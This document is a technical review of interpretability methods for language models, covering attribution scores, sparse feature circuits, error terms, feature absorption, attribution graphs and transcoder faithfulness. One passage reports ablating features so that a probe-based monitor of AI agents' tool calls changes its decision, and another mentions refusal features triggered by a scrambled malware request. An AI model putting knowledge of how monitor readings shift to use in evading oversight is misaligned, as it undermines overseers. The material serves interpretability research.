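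Xie and Al-Moubayed then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output, relative to the feature's activation on 100 background sentences. They averaged the signed scores over 2,000 other sentences. To measure the features' effects, they increased each of the 116 features in turn at the last token, in proportion to its usual activation, and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

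The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects. Correlations in the "size" column use absolute values, and those in the "direction" column use signed values. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods (identical) | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight alone | 0.096 | 0.410* |
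| Neural | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | not applicable |

For the neural probe, the three methods' rankings had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the sizes of the effects. The agreement between methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because all three explain the same probe and use the same background sentences. The results were also fragile, since none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed tested ten random sets of 20 features instead of all 116.

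The scores measure how much each feature contributes to the probe's output, but the interventions test its effect on GPT-2. For the linear probe, a feature's score on one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and the background average. This is exactly how far the probe's output falls when the feature returns to that average, so no attribution method could describe the probe better. The low correlation with GPT-2's behaviour must therefore come from the choice of probe, the averaging over sentences or the kind of intervention. A probe learns whatever predicts the label, which can include features that GPT-2's later layers do not use. Scoring features by their contribution to GPT-2's own logit difference would have tested the attribution methods more directly.

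Averaging causes a separate problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

weight × (average activation on the scored sentences − average activation on the background sentences)

The scored sentences and the background sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so a feature's average activation differs between them only through sampling error. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 on the scored sentences. If its average on the background sentences is 0.55, its average score is 2 × (0.50 − 0.55) = −0.1. If the background average is 0.45, the score is +0.1. The sign depends on which sentences were sampled, although the feature always pushes the probe towards "positive". Exact Shapley values for a neural probe also average to zero apart from sampling error, because swapping a scored sentence with a background sentence reverses the sign of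 every score.

This probably explains why the weight alone predicted the direction of the effects and the averaged scores did not. It also means that a signed sum over prompts can completely hide a feature's direction when the baseline is the average over similar prompts. Using a baseline of zero or averaging the positive and negative sentences separately avoids this.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared averaged scores with each sentence's own SHAP scores by ablating features in 100 sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the sentence's own scores predicted direction better, with mean correlations of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. The gap comes mostly from the negative correlations of the averaged scores, as the sentence's own scores were only slightly informative. All 100 sentences shared one set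 of averages from one background sample, so a different sample might change the negative correlations considerably.

The averaged scores correlated with the size of the effects at least as well as the sentence's own scores did, at 0.285 and 0.371 compared with 0.202 and 0.077, although the difference was not significant for the linear probe. The sentence's own scores had looked far better before Xie and Al-Moubayed excluded inactive features. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, and a sentence's own scores reflect which features are active in it.

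A final test used sentences edited so that the source of the sentiment was known. Each edit either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a clause such as "it was wonderful." to a neutral sentence. Features whose activation changed outranked features whose activation did not 79% of the time after insertions (an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance), but only 52% of the time after deletions (0.520). GPT-2's logit difference moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions usually affected the model.

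Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The two edits also differ in size and position. An insertion adds a whole clause immediately before the token where they read the features, while a deleted word may be anywhere in the sentence. A fairer comparison would insert and delete the same word at the same place.

### Circuits made of features

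*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024; ICLR 2025) scores features by their effect on the model's own output rather than using a probe. The researchers used dictionaries for the attention layers, neuron blocks and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Each sentence was paired with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

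The researchers treated every feature and every error term as a node, estimated the effect of replacing its value with its value in the partner sentence, and averaged the estimates over sentences. Attribution patching was accurate except in the earliest layers, where its scores were too small, so they used Integrated Gradients with ten steps. The circuit consisted of the nodes whose average score exceeded a cut-off in absolute value.

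A circuit can be tested by replacing every node outside it with its average value. In one such test, feature circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B kept most of the models' performance on new sentences. When the nodes were single neurons instead, keeping half of the performance took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating only a few nodes from a feature circuit eliminated the performance, even when all the error terms were kept. Scores computed on the model's own output can therefore be used to find features with a large joint effect.

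Node counts understate the size of the small circuits, because an error term counts as one node but contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. The researchers say this makes a comparison with neurons unfair. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because features there respond to particular words that don't recur in the new sentences. The circuits small enough to label by hand kept much less of the behaviour. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has", the researchers examined circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B, both with a faithfulness of 0.21.

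Average faithfulness can also hide large differences between sentences. Faithfulness is a ratio, and it becomes extreme on sentences where the full model does hardly better than the fully ablated one. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83 over 50,538 sentences. On the 16,433 sentences where the model strongly favored the right verb, the average was 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these and failed almost completely on the rest.

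David, who applied a similar method to GPT-2 small, was disappointed by how little the circuits explained. He looked at the highest-scoring feature for each of five prompts and found that it promoted the model's predicted word in only two of them, a closing parenthesis after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Five prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, and if an answer comes from many small contributions, the largest one may not indicate that answer. He also complained that in both successful cases, two of the three earlier features that contributed most to the top feature had no clear meaning, and the third promoted casual exclamations. Adding up the contributions correctly would therefore not have made the computation easier to understand.

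### What the error terms carry

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance, while removing those of the attention layers and neuron blocks did less harm. A dictionary can reproduce nearly all of an activation and still omit the part that affects the output. Suppose x = (10, 1) and the features reproduce (10, 0), which is 99% of the squared length. If the output depends only on the second number, so that g = (0, 1), every feature scores 0 and the error term receives the entire attribution of 1.

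*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which the size of a component was a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In one, researchers isolated a component that typically held only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's activation. When they replaced it with the same component from a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. When they replaced everything else instead, it appeared there in 5%. In another, 593 of a dictionary's features represented a direction that had almost no effect on the output after the first token. Neither experiment measured how much of an important component a dictionary's error term contained, but both are reasons to measure the error term's effect as well as its size.

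The errors also cannot be expected to average out like random noise. Shi and colleagues report that a linear formula can predict part of the error term from the activation, with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72 across dictionaries. Larger dictionaries tend to have their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Much of the omission would therefore remain after summing over more features or prompts, like the shared bias in the earlier example of 10,000 features.

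Some of what the error terms carry reaches the output through later features. In Gemma-2-2B, on sentences with a relative clause, replacing the residual stream's error terms at the last token with their averages, in all but the final two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Setting selected features back to their normal values then repaired the damage to varying degrees:

- Restoring the single highest-scoring feature in layer 18 had no effect.
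- Restoring the top 25 features in layer 18 raised faithfulness to about 0.6, and adding those in layer 19 raised it to between 0.8 and 0.9.
- Restoring as few as three features per layer in layers 16 to 21 brought it back to about 1.

One explanation is that the error terms contain intermediate steps in the computation of these features. If so, adding the scores of error terms and later features counts the same contribution twice, as with the heads in layers 7 and 8. However, restoring a late feature also adds information from the undamaged run close to the point where the model predicts the verb, which could repair many kinds of damage. The experiment shows that restoring the features is enough to recover the behaviour, but the error terms may also affect the output by other routes. Attribution graphs, discussed in the next section, include error terms as nodes for the same reason.

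### Removing more and more features

A single joint ablation measures the effect for only one number of features. Repeating it with the top 5, 10 and 50 features, as was done in three experiments, shows how quickly the effect grows as more features are ablated.

The first test used Gemma-2-2B and a task that requires induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. Given A B … A, the model should predict B. The experimenter ranked features in layer 12 by how much more active they were on such patterns than on matched controls.

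In the second experiment, reported in *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a dictionary of 1,024 features for layer 9 of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. He ranked the features by how much more active they were when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the repeated name.

The third test, in *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), concerns a monitor for AI agents. A linear probe reads a model's features before each step and estimates the probability that the step requires an external tool, such as a search or a calculation. Tatsat and Shater ablated the top features and ran the probe again.

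| Experiment | Effect measured | Number of features removed: effect |
|---|---|---|
| Induction, Gemma-2-2B | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 5: 2.6; 10: 4.7; 25: 8.9; 50: 10.1 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | Fall in logit difference (from 3.71) | 1: 0.11; 3: 0.17; 5: 0.24; 10: 0.39; 15: 0.38 |
| Tool monitor, GPT-OSS 20B | Average change in probability | 5: 0.24; 10: 0.43; 20: 0.38 |
| Tool monitor, Gemma 3 27B | Average change in probability | 50: 0.03; 100: 0.06; 200: 0.15 |

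In the induction experiment, removing 50 random features lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, so the top 50 did matter, but removing them left most of the original accuracy of about 58%. The first five features removed lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points each, and the last 25 by about 0.05 points each. Either the later features have smaller effects or they overlap with features already removed, and distinguishing these explanations would require ablating the features separately. The result also varied with the dictionary. Removing the top 50 features lowered accuracy by 10.1, 18.8 and 12.2 points for three dictionaries trained from different random starting points.

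Tests on the same model showed that a feature's apparent cause can depend on how a component's output is replaced. Setting the output of one attention head to zero cut the activity of the top induction feature by 57%, which made the head look like the feature's main source. Replacing the head's output with its average instead raised the feature's activity by 7%.

After Munigety removed 15 features, the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. He concludes from the flat curve that the network has redundant routes to the answer, but simple addition predicts nearly the same curve. Removing features lowers the average logit difference only slightly, mainly because each feature affects only the prompts where its own name is the answer. On those prompts, removing each of the ten strongest lowered the difference by between 0.30 and 1.16. If the 16 names are equally common, these ten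 effects add up to an average fall of 0.41 over all prompts, close to the measured 0.39.

Redundancy is still plausible within a single prompt. Removing a name's feature lowers the logit difference on that name's prompts by about 0.67, leaving more than 80% of its usual value. Testing for redundancy would require ablating many features that are active on the same prompt, and a curve averaged over different names doesn't measure the effect of that.

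Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time, and the least selective feature also had one of the smaller effects. His test with reworded sentences gives clearer evidence that a feature's activity and effect can diverge. The features remained 80% to 90% as active, but the average effect of ablating them on their own prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.42.

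In the tool monitor, removing ten features reversed the probe's decision on 4 of 10 steps for GPT-OSS 20B, while removing 200 features reversed 1 of 10 for Gemma 3 27B. Tatsat and Shater interpret this as a signal that is concentrated in GPT-OSS and spread out in Gemma. A simpler explanation is that the probes were built differently. The GPT-OSS probe used 200 features and a lasso penalty, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. The Gemma probe used 2,000 features and an elastic-net penalty, which tends to share weight among correlated features. Ten steps per model is also a very small sample, and, as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, the ablations changed the probe's reading but didn't test whether the model itself would call a tool.

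The three experiments ranked features by activity or by usefulness to a probe, not by their attribution scores for the model's output, so a slow rise in the curve may partly reflect a poor choice of features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* did use attribution scores and eliminated the behaviour with only a few ablations, though on a different task and with features from many layers. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of ranking on the same task with the same dictionary. Such a comparison should also plot the sum of the attribution scores beside each joint effect.

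### One cause, many weak scores

A dictionary with more features often replaces one general feature with several specific ones, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with a lower-case "l" and an upper-case "L". If each case occurs on half of the prompts and the letter always contributes 1 to the output, each feature has an average score of 0.5. With a hundred equally common variants, each would average 0.01.

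Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another dictionary, one feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction, ablating the feature had almost no effect.

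The sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to turn off a general feature whenever a more specific one is active. Suppose that "short" and "starts with S" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1. Two separate features would each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them represents both with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "short" feature covers both directions and the "starts with S" feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial dataset where one feature occurred only when another did. They also found it in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on real language models.

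Absorption can hide part of a cause's effect even when every score is accurate. Suppose the property "starts with S" adds 1 to the output on each of 1,000 prompts. The general feature for this property is active on 800 of them, and 100 word features each absorb the effect on two of the rest. The general feature has an average score of 0.8, and each word feature gets 0.002 from this cause. The scores add up to 1, but any reasonable cut-off would discard the word features and lose a fifth of the effect. Ablating the general feature would also miss that fifth.

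Shi and colleagues report that enlarging the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved the reconstruction of activations for all seven designs in one benchmark but worsened absorption for six of them. The measured absorption rates are probably too low, because Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if the general features were completely inactive and a single other feature had a much larger effect than the rest.

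Splitting can occur even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example with just two clusters of points, where a random dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a better training score than the best dictionary of two, provided the sparsity penalty was not too large. A long list of small scores may therefore come from the way the dictionary was trained, even if the model's answer has only a few causes. One way to check is to group features whose directions share a component, remove that component from all of them at once, and compare the effect with the sum of the features' scores along that component.

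## Attribution graphs, which add contributions along many paths

Learned features in different layers feed one another, so a sum of their separate scores can count the same contribution several times. An attribution graph starts with only the direct contributions from each feature to later features or to the output. The analyst then adds up the contributions along every path that leads to the output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the version that most later tools follow and applied it to a small 18-layer language model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

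### A linear substitute for one prompt

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a set of features, but it doesn't show how the next MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons, transforms that activation. Each neuron in that layer applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of many features, so no single weight connects an earlier feature to a later one. A transcoder is a network that predicts the MLP layer's output from its input, using a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature has its own nonlinearity, a threshold below which the feature is off. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers.

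Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on a given token, and predicts MLP outputs with a normalised error of 11.5%. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

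When the transcoder's predictions replaced every MLP layer of the 18-layer model, these errors changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out easy prompts, on which the original model was more than 80% confident.

They therefore build a separate substitute for each prompt, the local replacement model, in three steps:

1. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
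2. They freeze the attention weights and the denominators of the normalisation steps at their values from the original run.
3. They add an error node for each layer and token position, which supplies whatever the transcoder failed to predict there.

On this prompt, the local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and output as the original model. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because a transcoder with random weights would produce the same match, with its error nodes supplying nearly everything.

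The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is

contribution = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) adds up all the routes between the two through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. Apart from a constant, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold, and those to a logit add up to the logit. Direct effects are linear, so doubling a source's activation doubles what it adds to each target's input. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, obtain the same exact sum in an image generator.

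*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds attribution graphs without transcoders, from the model's own neurons, by treating each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant. Where the model multiplies two quantities, *ADAG* halves the gradient. For x₁·x₂ with both inputs equal to 1, this gives each input 0.5, as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do.

### Adding up the paths

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of contributions, so Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by their influence on the output. They take the absolute value of every contribution and divide the contributions to each node by their total, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. Let A be the table of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A² then contains the total strength of all two-step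 paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on, so the sum over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series stops after a finite number of terms because contributions only run forwards. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output logit, or an average over several likely tokens weighted by their probabilities.

Taking absolute values hides cancellation. Suppose that a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, and that its threshold is 0.

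| Source | Contribution | Share of influence | Feature's activation if this source is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +10 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Second | −9 | 0.47 | 10 |

The net input is only 1, but the two sources have almost equal shares of it. Removing the first lowers the activation by 1, and removing the second raises it by 9. The shares therefore don't predict the direction or the relative size of the effects.

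Influence shares based on absolute values can be even more misleading for a group of sources. If three sources contribute +10, −10 and +1, the first two together receive 95% of the influence, although removing both would not change the net input. The third source, which accounts for the whole net input, receives the other 5%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative contributions to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. In this example, that would give the first source 91% of the influence and hide the second source's suppression.

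Dividing by the total also removes the scale. Suppose the feature with contributions of +10 and −9 adds 1 to a logit and another feature adds 3. Their shares are 0.25 and 0.75, so the influence of the −9 source on the logit is 0.47 × 0.25, or 0.12. Removing that source raises the logit by 9, as the signed contributions would have predicted. Removing the other feature, which has six times as much influence, lowers the logit by 3.

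Influence also can't be added up over nodes at different depths, because the same path would be counted more than once. In a single chain from a prompt word through two features to the logit, the word and both features each have an influence of 1, for a total of 3. Direct contributions avoid this double counting. The total is clearer for nodes that don't feed each other, where it is their share of all the path strength reaching the output.

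In Mazur and colleagues' image generator, a graph for one feature typically has about 10,000 nodes, so they merge the nodes for the same feature at different image positions and add their signed contributions. This keeps the overall total exact, but they note that it allows another kind of cancellation, in which a positive contribution at one position can offset a negative one at another and make the feature look unimportant.

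### How much influence comes from error nodes

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues measure the resulting gap in two ways. The graph completeness score looks at each node's inputs and asks what share comes from features or the words of the prompt instead of error nodes, then averages these shares, weighted by the nodes' influence. The replacement score is the share of path strength that reaches all the way back to the prompt. For a sample prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", they list these scores:

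| Type of transcoder | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores differ greatly because losses compound along a path. If every node gets a share c of its input from sources other than errors, a path of n steps keeps a share cⁿ. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer. These lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to those in the table. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from shorter paths rather than better predictions at each step.

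*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model, about 0.95 for graph completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose. Both scores also use the absolute values of contributions, so they don't measure the share of a logit that the features supply. If features add 10 to a logit and error nodes subtract 9, the features' share of the influence is 0.53, although the logit is only a tenth of what the features contributed.

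Pruning discards further contributions. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the highest-ranked nodes until they hold 80% of the total influence, then keep the contributions that hold 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections. They count the discarded nodes as errors when they recompute the scores. For a prompt that asks the model to finish an acronym, the results were:

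| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The total used for the cut-off counts a path once for every node on it, so keeping 80% of the influence doesn't mean keeping 80% of the behaviour. The discarded nodes have the smallest individual influence, but many of them could matter together, like the weak features in the earlier cut-off example. A pruned graph is good for finding the main paths, but its remaining contributions are not a complete account of the logit.

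### Changing one fact

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed a model but not its transcoder to test directly what error nodes can conceal. They edited Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, which replaces one fact by altering the weights of a few MLP layers. In one example, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then built graphs for the original and edited models with the same cross-layer transcoder, which had been trained only on the original.

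Across 20 edits, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, but the graph completeness score fell by only about 0.06. Rephrased prompts about the same fact gave similar results. Neither score changed much on prompts about related facts that the edit should not have affected.

One local failure can produce such different drops in the two scores. Suppose that a word of the prompt feeds a chain of four features ending at the logit. With no errors, both scores are 1. If the first feature instead receives 30% of its input from an error node, the replacement score falls to 0.7, but the completeness score falls only to 0.94 because the other three features and the logit still have complete inputs. An edit to how the model processes the subject of a sentence could have a similar effect, since many of the paths that matter for the answer start there.

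Over 500 edits, 94% of the feature nodes in the edited models' graphs had been inactive in the original models. Friedman and Song keep only changes larger than nearly all the changes on prompts about related facts, which reduces this share to 14%. Each edit changed only one fact, so a graph with many small contributions may partly reflect a transcoder handling unfamiliar activations poorly rather than a computation that the model spreads over many parts.

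The gap between the scores persisted when the same model contained several edits. The replacement score fell from 0.47 with one edit to 0.36 with ten, while the completeness score fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

Retraining the transcoder on the edited model barely helped, but this was a weak test of retraining. Friedman and Song trained it on Wikipedia text and stopped once its overall accuracy matched that of the original transcoder on the original model, which every run achieved at the first check, after 100 steps. A transcoder can therefore have good average accuracy on ordinary text and still produce a bad graph for a particular fact.

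### Testing the graph on the original model

The contributions in a graph are exact only for the run that produced it. To test whether they predict the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation, insert the altered MLP outputs into the original model over a chosen range of layers, and recompute the later layers. They keep the attention weights at their normal values.

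On 20 prompts, researchers ablated each feature and measured how much the original model's next-token probabilities changed. The size of this change correlated best with the feature's total influence, next best with its direct contribution to the logit, and least with its activation. Including indirect paths therefore improved the prediction. Because the comparison used logarithms of the sizes, it tests whether features with more influence have larger effects. It does not test whether the influences of a group of features add up to the group's effect.

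They also compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with how much ablating the first changed the second. The rank correlation was 0.72, again over 20 prompts. This is encouraging, but part of the agreement follows from the design. With attention frozen, an altered feature affects its direct targets through the same fixed weights that the graph uses, so, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, the experiment is almost bound to confirm direct contributions. It is more informative about whether effects continue to spread as predicted beyond those targets. Computing the correlation only for feature pairs without a direct connection would be a stricter test.

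In a third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The disagreement grew over later layers, especially in the size of the shifts. They suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, which can't adjust when the residual stream grows or shrinks.

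Larger dictionaries gave larger errors in size and slightly worse agreement in direction, even though their replacement and completeness scores were better. A graph can therefore attribute less to its error nodes and still predict a response many layers later less accurately. Freezing attention in both models also makes the comparison an easier test than an ordinary ablation, in which attention can change in response.

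In tests on particular prompts, the effects were mostly in the predicted direction. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place while keeping the approximate size. Reversing the features for a 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

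These experiments provide less evidence about the sizes of contributions. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of related features at once, and they pick the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. They often need to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changes the output too little. They suggest that even a correct graph captures only part of each mechanism. If so, the listed features' contributions would poorly predict the effect of switching those features off.

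Friedman and Song compared choosing features by influence with choosing those whose activation and influence changed most after an edit. They altered each group of features together in the original model. A group containing the 5% of candidates that changed most raised the new answer's logit by a median of 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equally large group chosen by influence. The two groups were about equally effective at suppressing the old answer, lowering its logit by 42.4 and 41.3. After the filter for small changes was applied, the influence group lowered the old answer's logit by more, 35.3 compared with 24.8. Friedman and Song multiplied activations by up to eight and used the most effective setting, so these results concern the choice of features, not the accuracy of a predicted total.

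Mazur and colleagues also found graphs useful for choosing which features to change. When they tried to correct an image generator's preference for a typical colour, changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. People who didn't know which intervention had produced each image judged the results.

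### Missing contributions

When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information a head copies but not why the head attends to a particular word. If a head's output is an attention weight times a copied value, the graph attributes all of the output to the value and none to the features that set the weight. Ablating those features in the original model could still remove the output, just as setting either x₁ or x₂ to zero makes x₁·x₂ zero.

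Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which this omission makes the graph almost useless. Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and answers "B". The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In further experiments, they found three features that seem to mark the correct option and are crucial to the answer, apparently because they direct attention to that option.

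An attention score depends on products of features at the attending token and features at the token it attends to, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest assigning contributions to pairs of features. With about 100 active features at each token, each pair of tokens has around 10,000 feature pairs. Interactions may also spread over several heads, so examining one head at a time could mislead.

Most tools from 2026 haven't solved this problem. Arora and colleagues block gradients through the attention-weight calculation, and Mazur and colleagues freeze those weights. Draye and colleagues also freeze them but plan to add attention, and they point to methods from 2025 for doing so. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists extending cross-layer transcoders to attention patterns and normalisation as an open question.

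Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for a known person suppress features that lead the model to decline a question. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan therefore leaves out the suppressed features and the contributions that kept them inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found both by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". An analyst can add a specific inactive feature to the graph, but there are tens of millions to choose from.

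In some graphs, so many nodes are error nodes that very little can be traced. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph showed active features related to refusal but not what in the request had activated them.

### Interference between features

Analysts who want a general account of a model, rather than one graph per prompt, can read the weights between features directly. However, many of these weights are misleading. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have some weight between them, even if they are never active on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

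In a check of feature pairs against about 150 million tokens of text, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights, those above the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together. Such weights contribute nothing on any of those tokens, so ranking by weight alone can place unused connections near the top.

Interference doesn't add false contributions to a graph for one prompt in the same way, because a source with zero activation contributes zero. Averaging over prompts therefore removes much of the problem. Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight V between source i and target j by a measure of how active they are together:

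average contribution = V · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here E is an average over the text. If two features are never active together, the result is zero, however large the weight between them. This also removes real suppression, because a feature that always keeps another off is never active with it, so even the strongest possible inhibition gets an average contribution of zero. The activity measure can also dominate the result, giving some extremely small weights high scores.

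### Which model does the graph explain?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an attribution graph primarily explains the substitute model, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. In one experiment they discuss, Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph included a feature for Texas. When researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the original model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of test as the best available standard of evidence, because the substitute can't force the original to give the predicted answer. They add that it only reduces the problem, since the features that researchers manipulate still belong to the transcoder.

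Ameisen and colleagues largely agree about the status of the graphs, which they treat as hypotheses to test by intervention. They say that matching activations can't guarantee matching mechanisms. The remaining disagreement is about how often activations match when the mechanisms differ, and how much to trust an untested part of a graph.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) found that a cross-layer transcoder reproduced a small network's outputs but not its circuit. They set the network's weights by hand so that the first layer compares a with b and c with d, and the second layer checks whether both pairs differ. The transcoder matched both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

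A graph from this transcoder would have no path through the second layer's computation, even though its contributions would still add up to the right output. The graph would predict that blocking the first layer's results from reaching the second leaves the answer unchanged, but in the real network this destroys the answer.

The training objective can encourage such shortcuts. Its sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so one feature that does two jobs can incur a smaller penalty than two separate features, as in feature absorption. The transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by having an early feature write the result of a later step.

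The evidence from language models is weaker, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that it is indirect. In GPT-2 small, they found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for single layers had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all contributions to the top logit came from cross-layer features in the first two layers. But cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge a repeated feature into one early copy, so some shift towards early layers would occur even if every graph were correct. A reader who changed the penalty to count each layer's vector separately, in transcoders for Qwen 3, saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

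Another reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than the 16 used in training. Lange and colleagues replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently. Their stricter standard is the relevant one for predicting ablations, because an ablation changes the intermediate steps.

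Transcoders for a single layer can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each position of its input separately. When about 5% of the training data was the same input, with 1s in the first three positions and 0s elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature just for that input. The original layer treats the three positions independently, but the transcoder's slopes at that input make each output depend on all three. Contributions based on these slopes would credit a position for outputs it doesn't affect in the original layer.

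Olah removed the special feature by also training the transcoder to match the original layer's slopes. To save computation, he matched them along random directions instead of using the full table of slopes. He calls the result preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a language model, where some slopes may only reflect unrelated features that share the same neurons.

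## Attribution in investigations of misbehaving models

An attribution graph explains a single answer. To find out why a model keeps misbehaving, an investigator needs scores that can be averaged over many answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed such scores using a dictionary of about two million learned features ("latents") for a middle layer of a language model.

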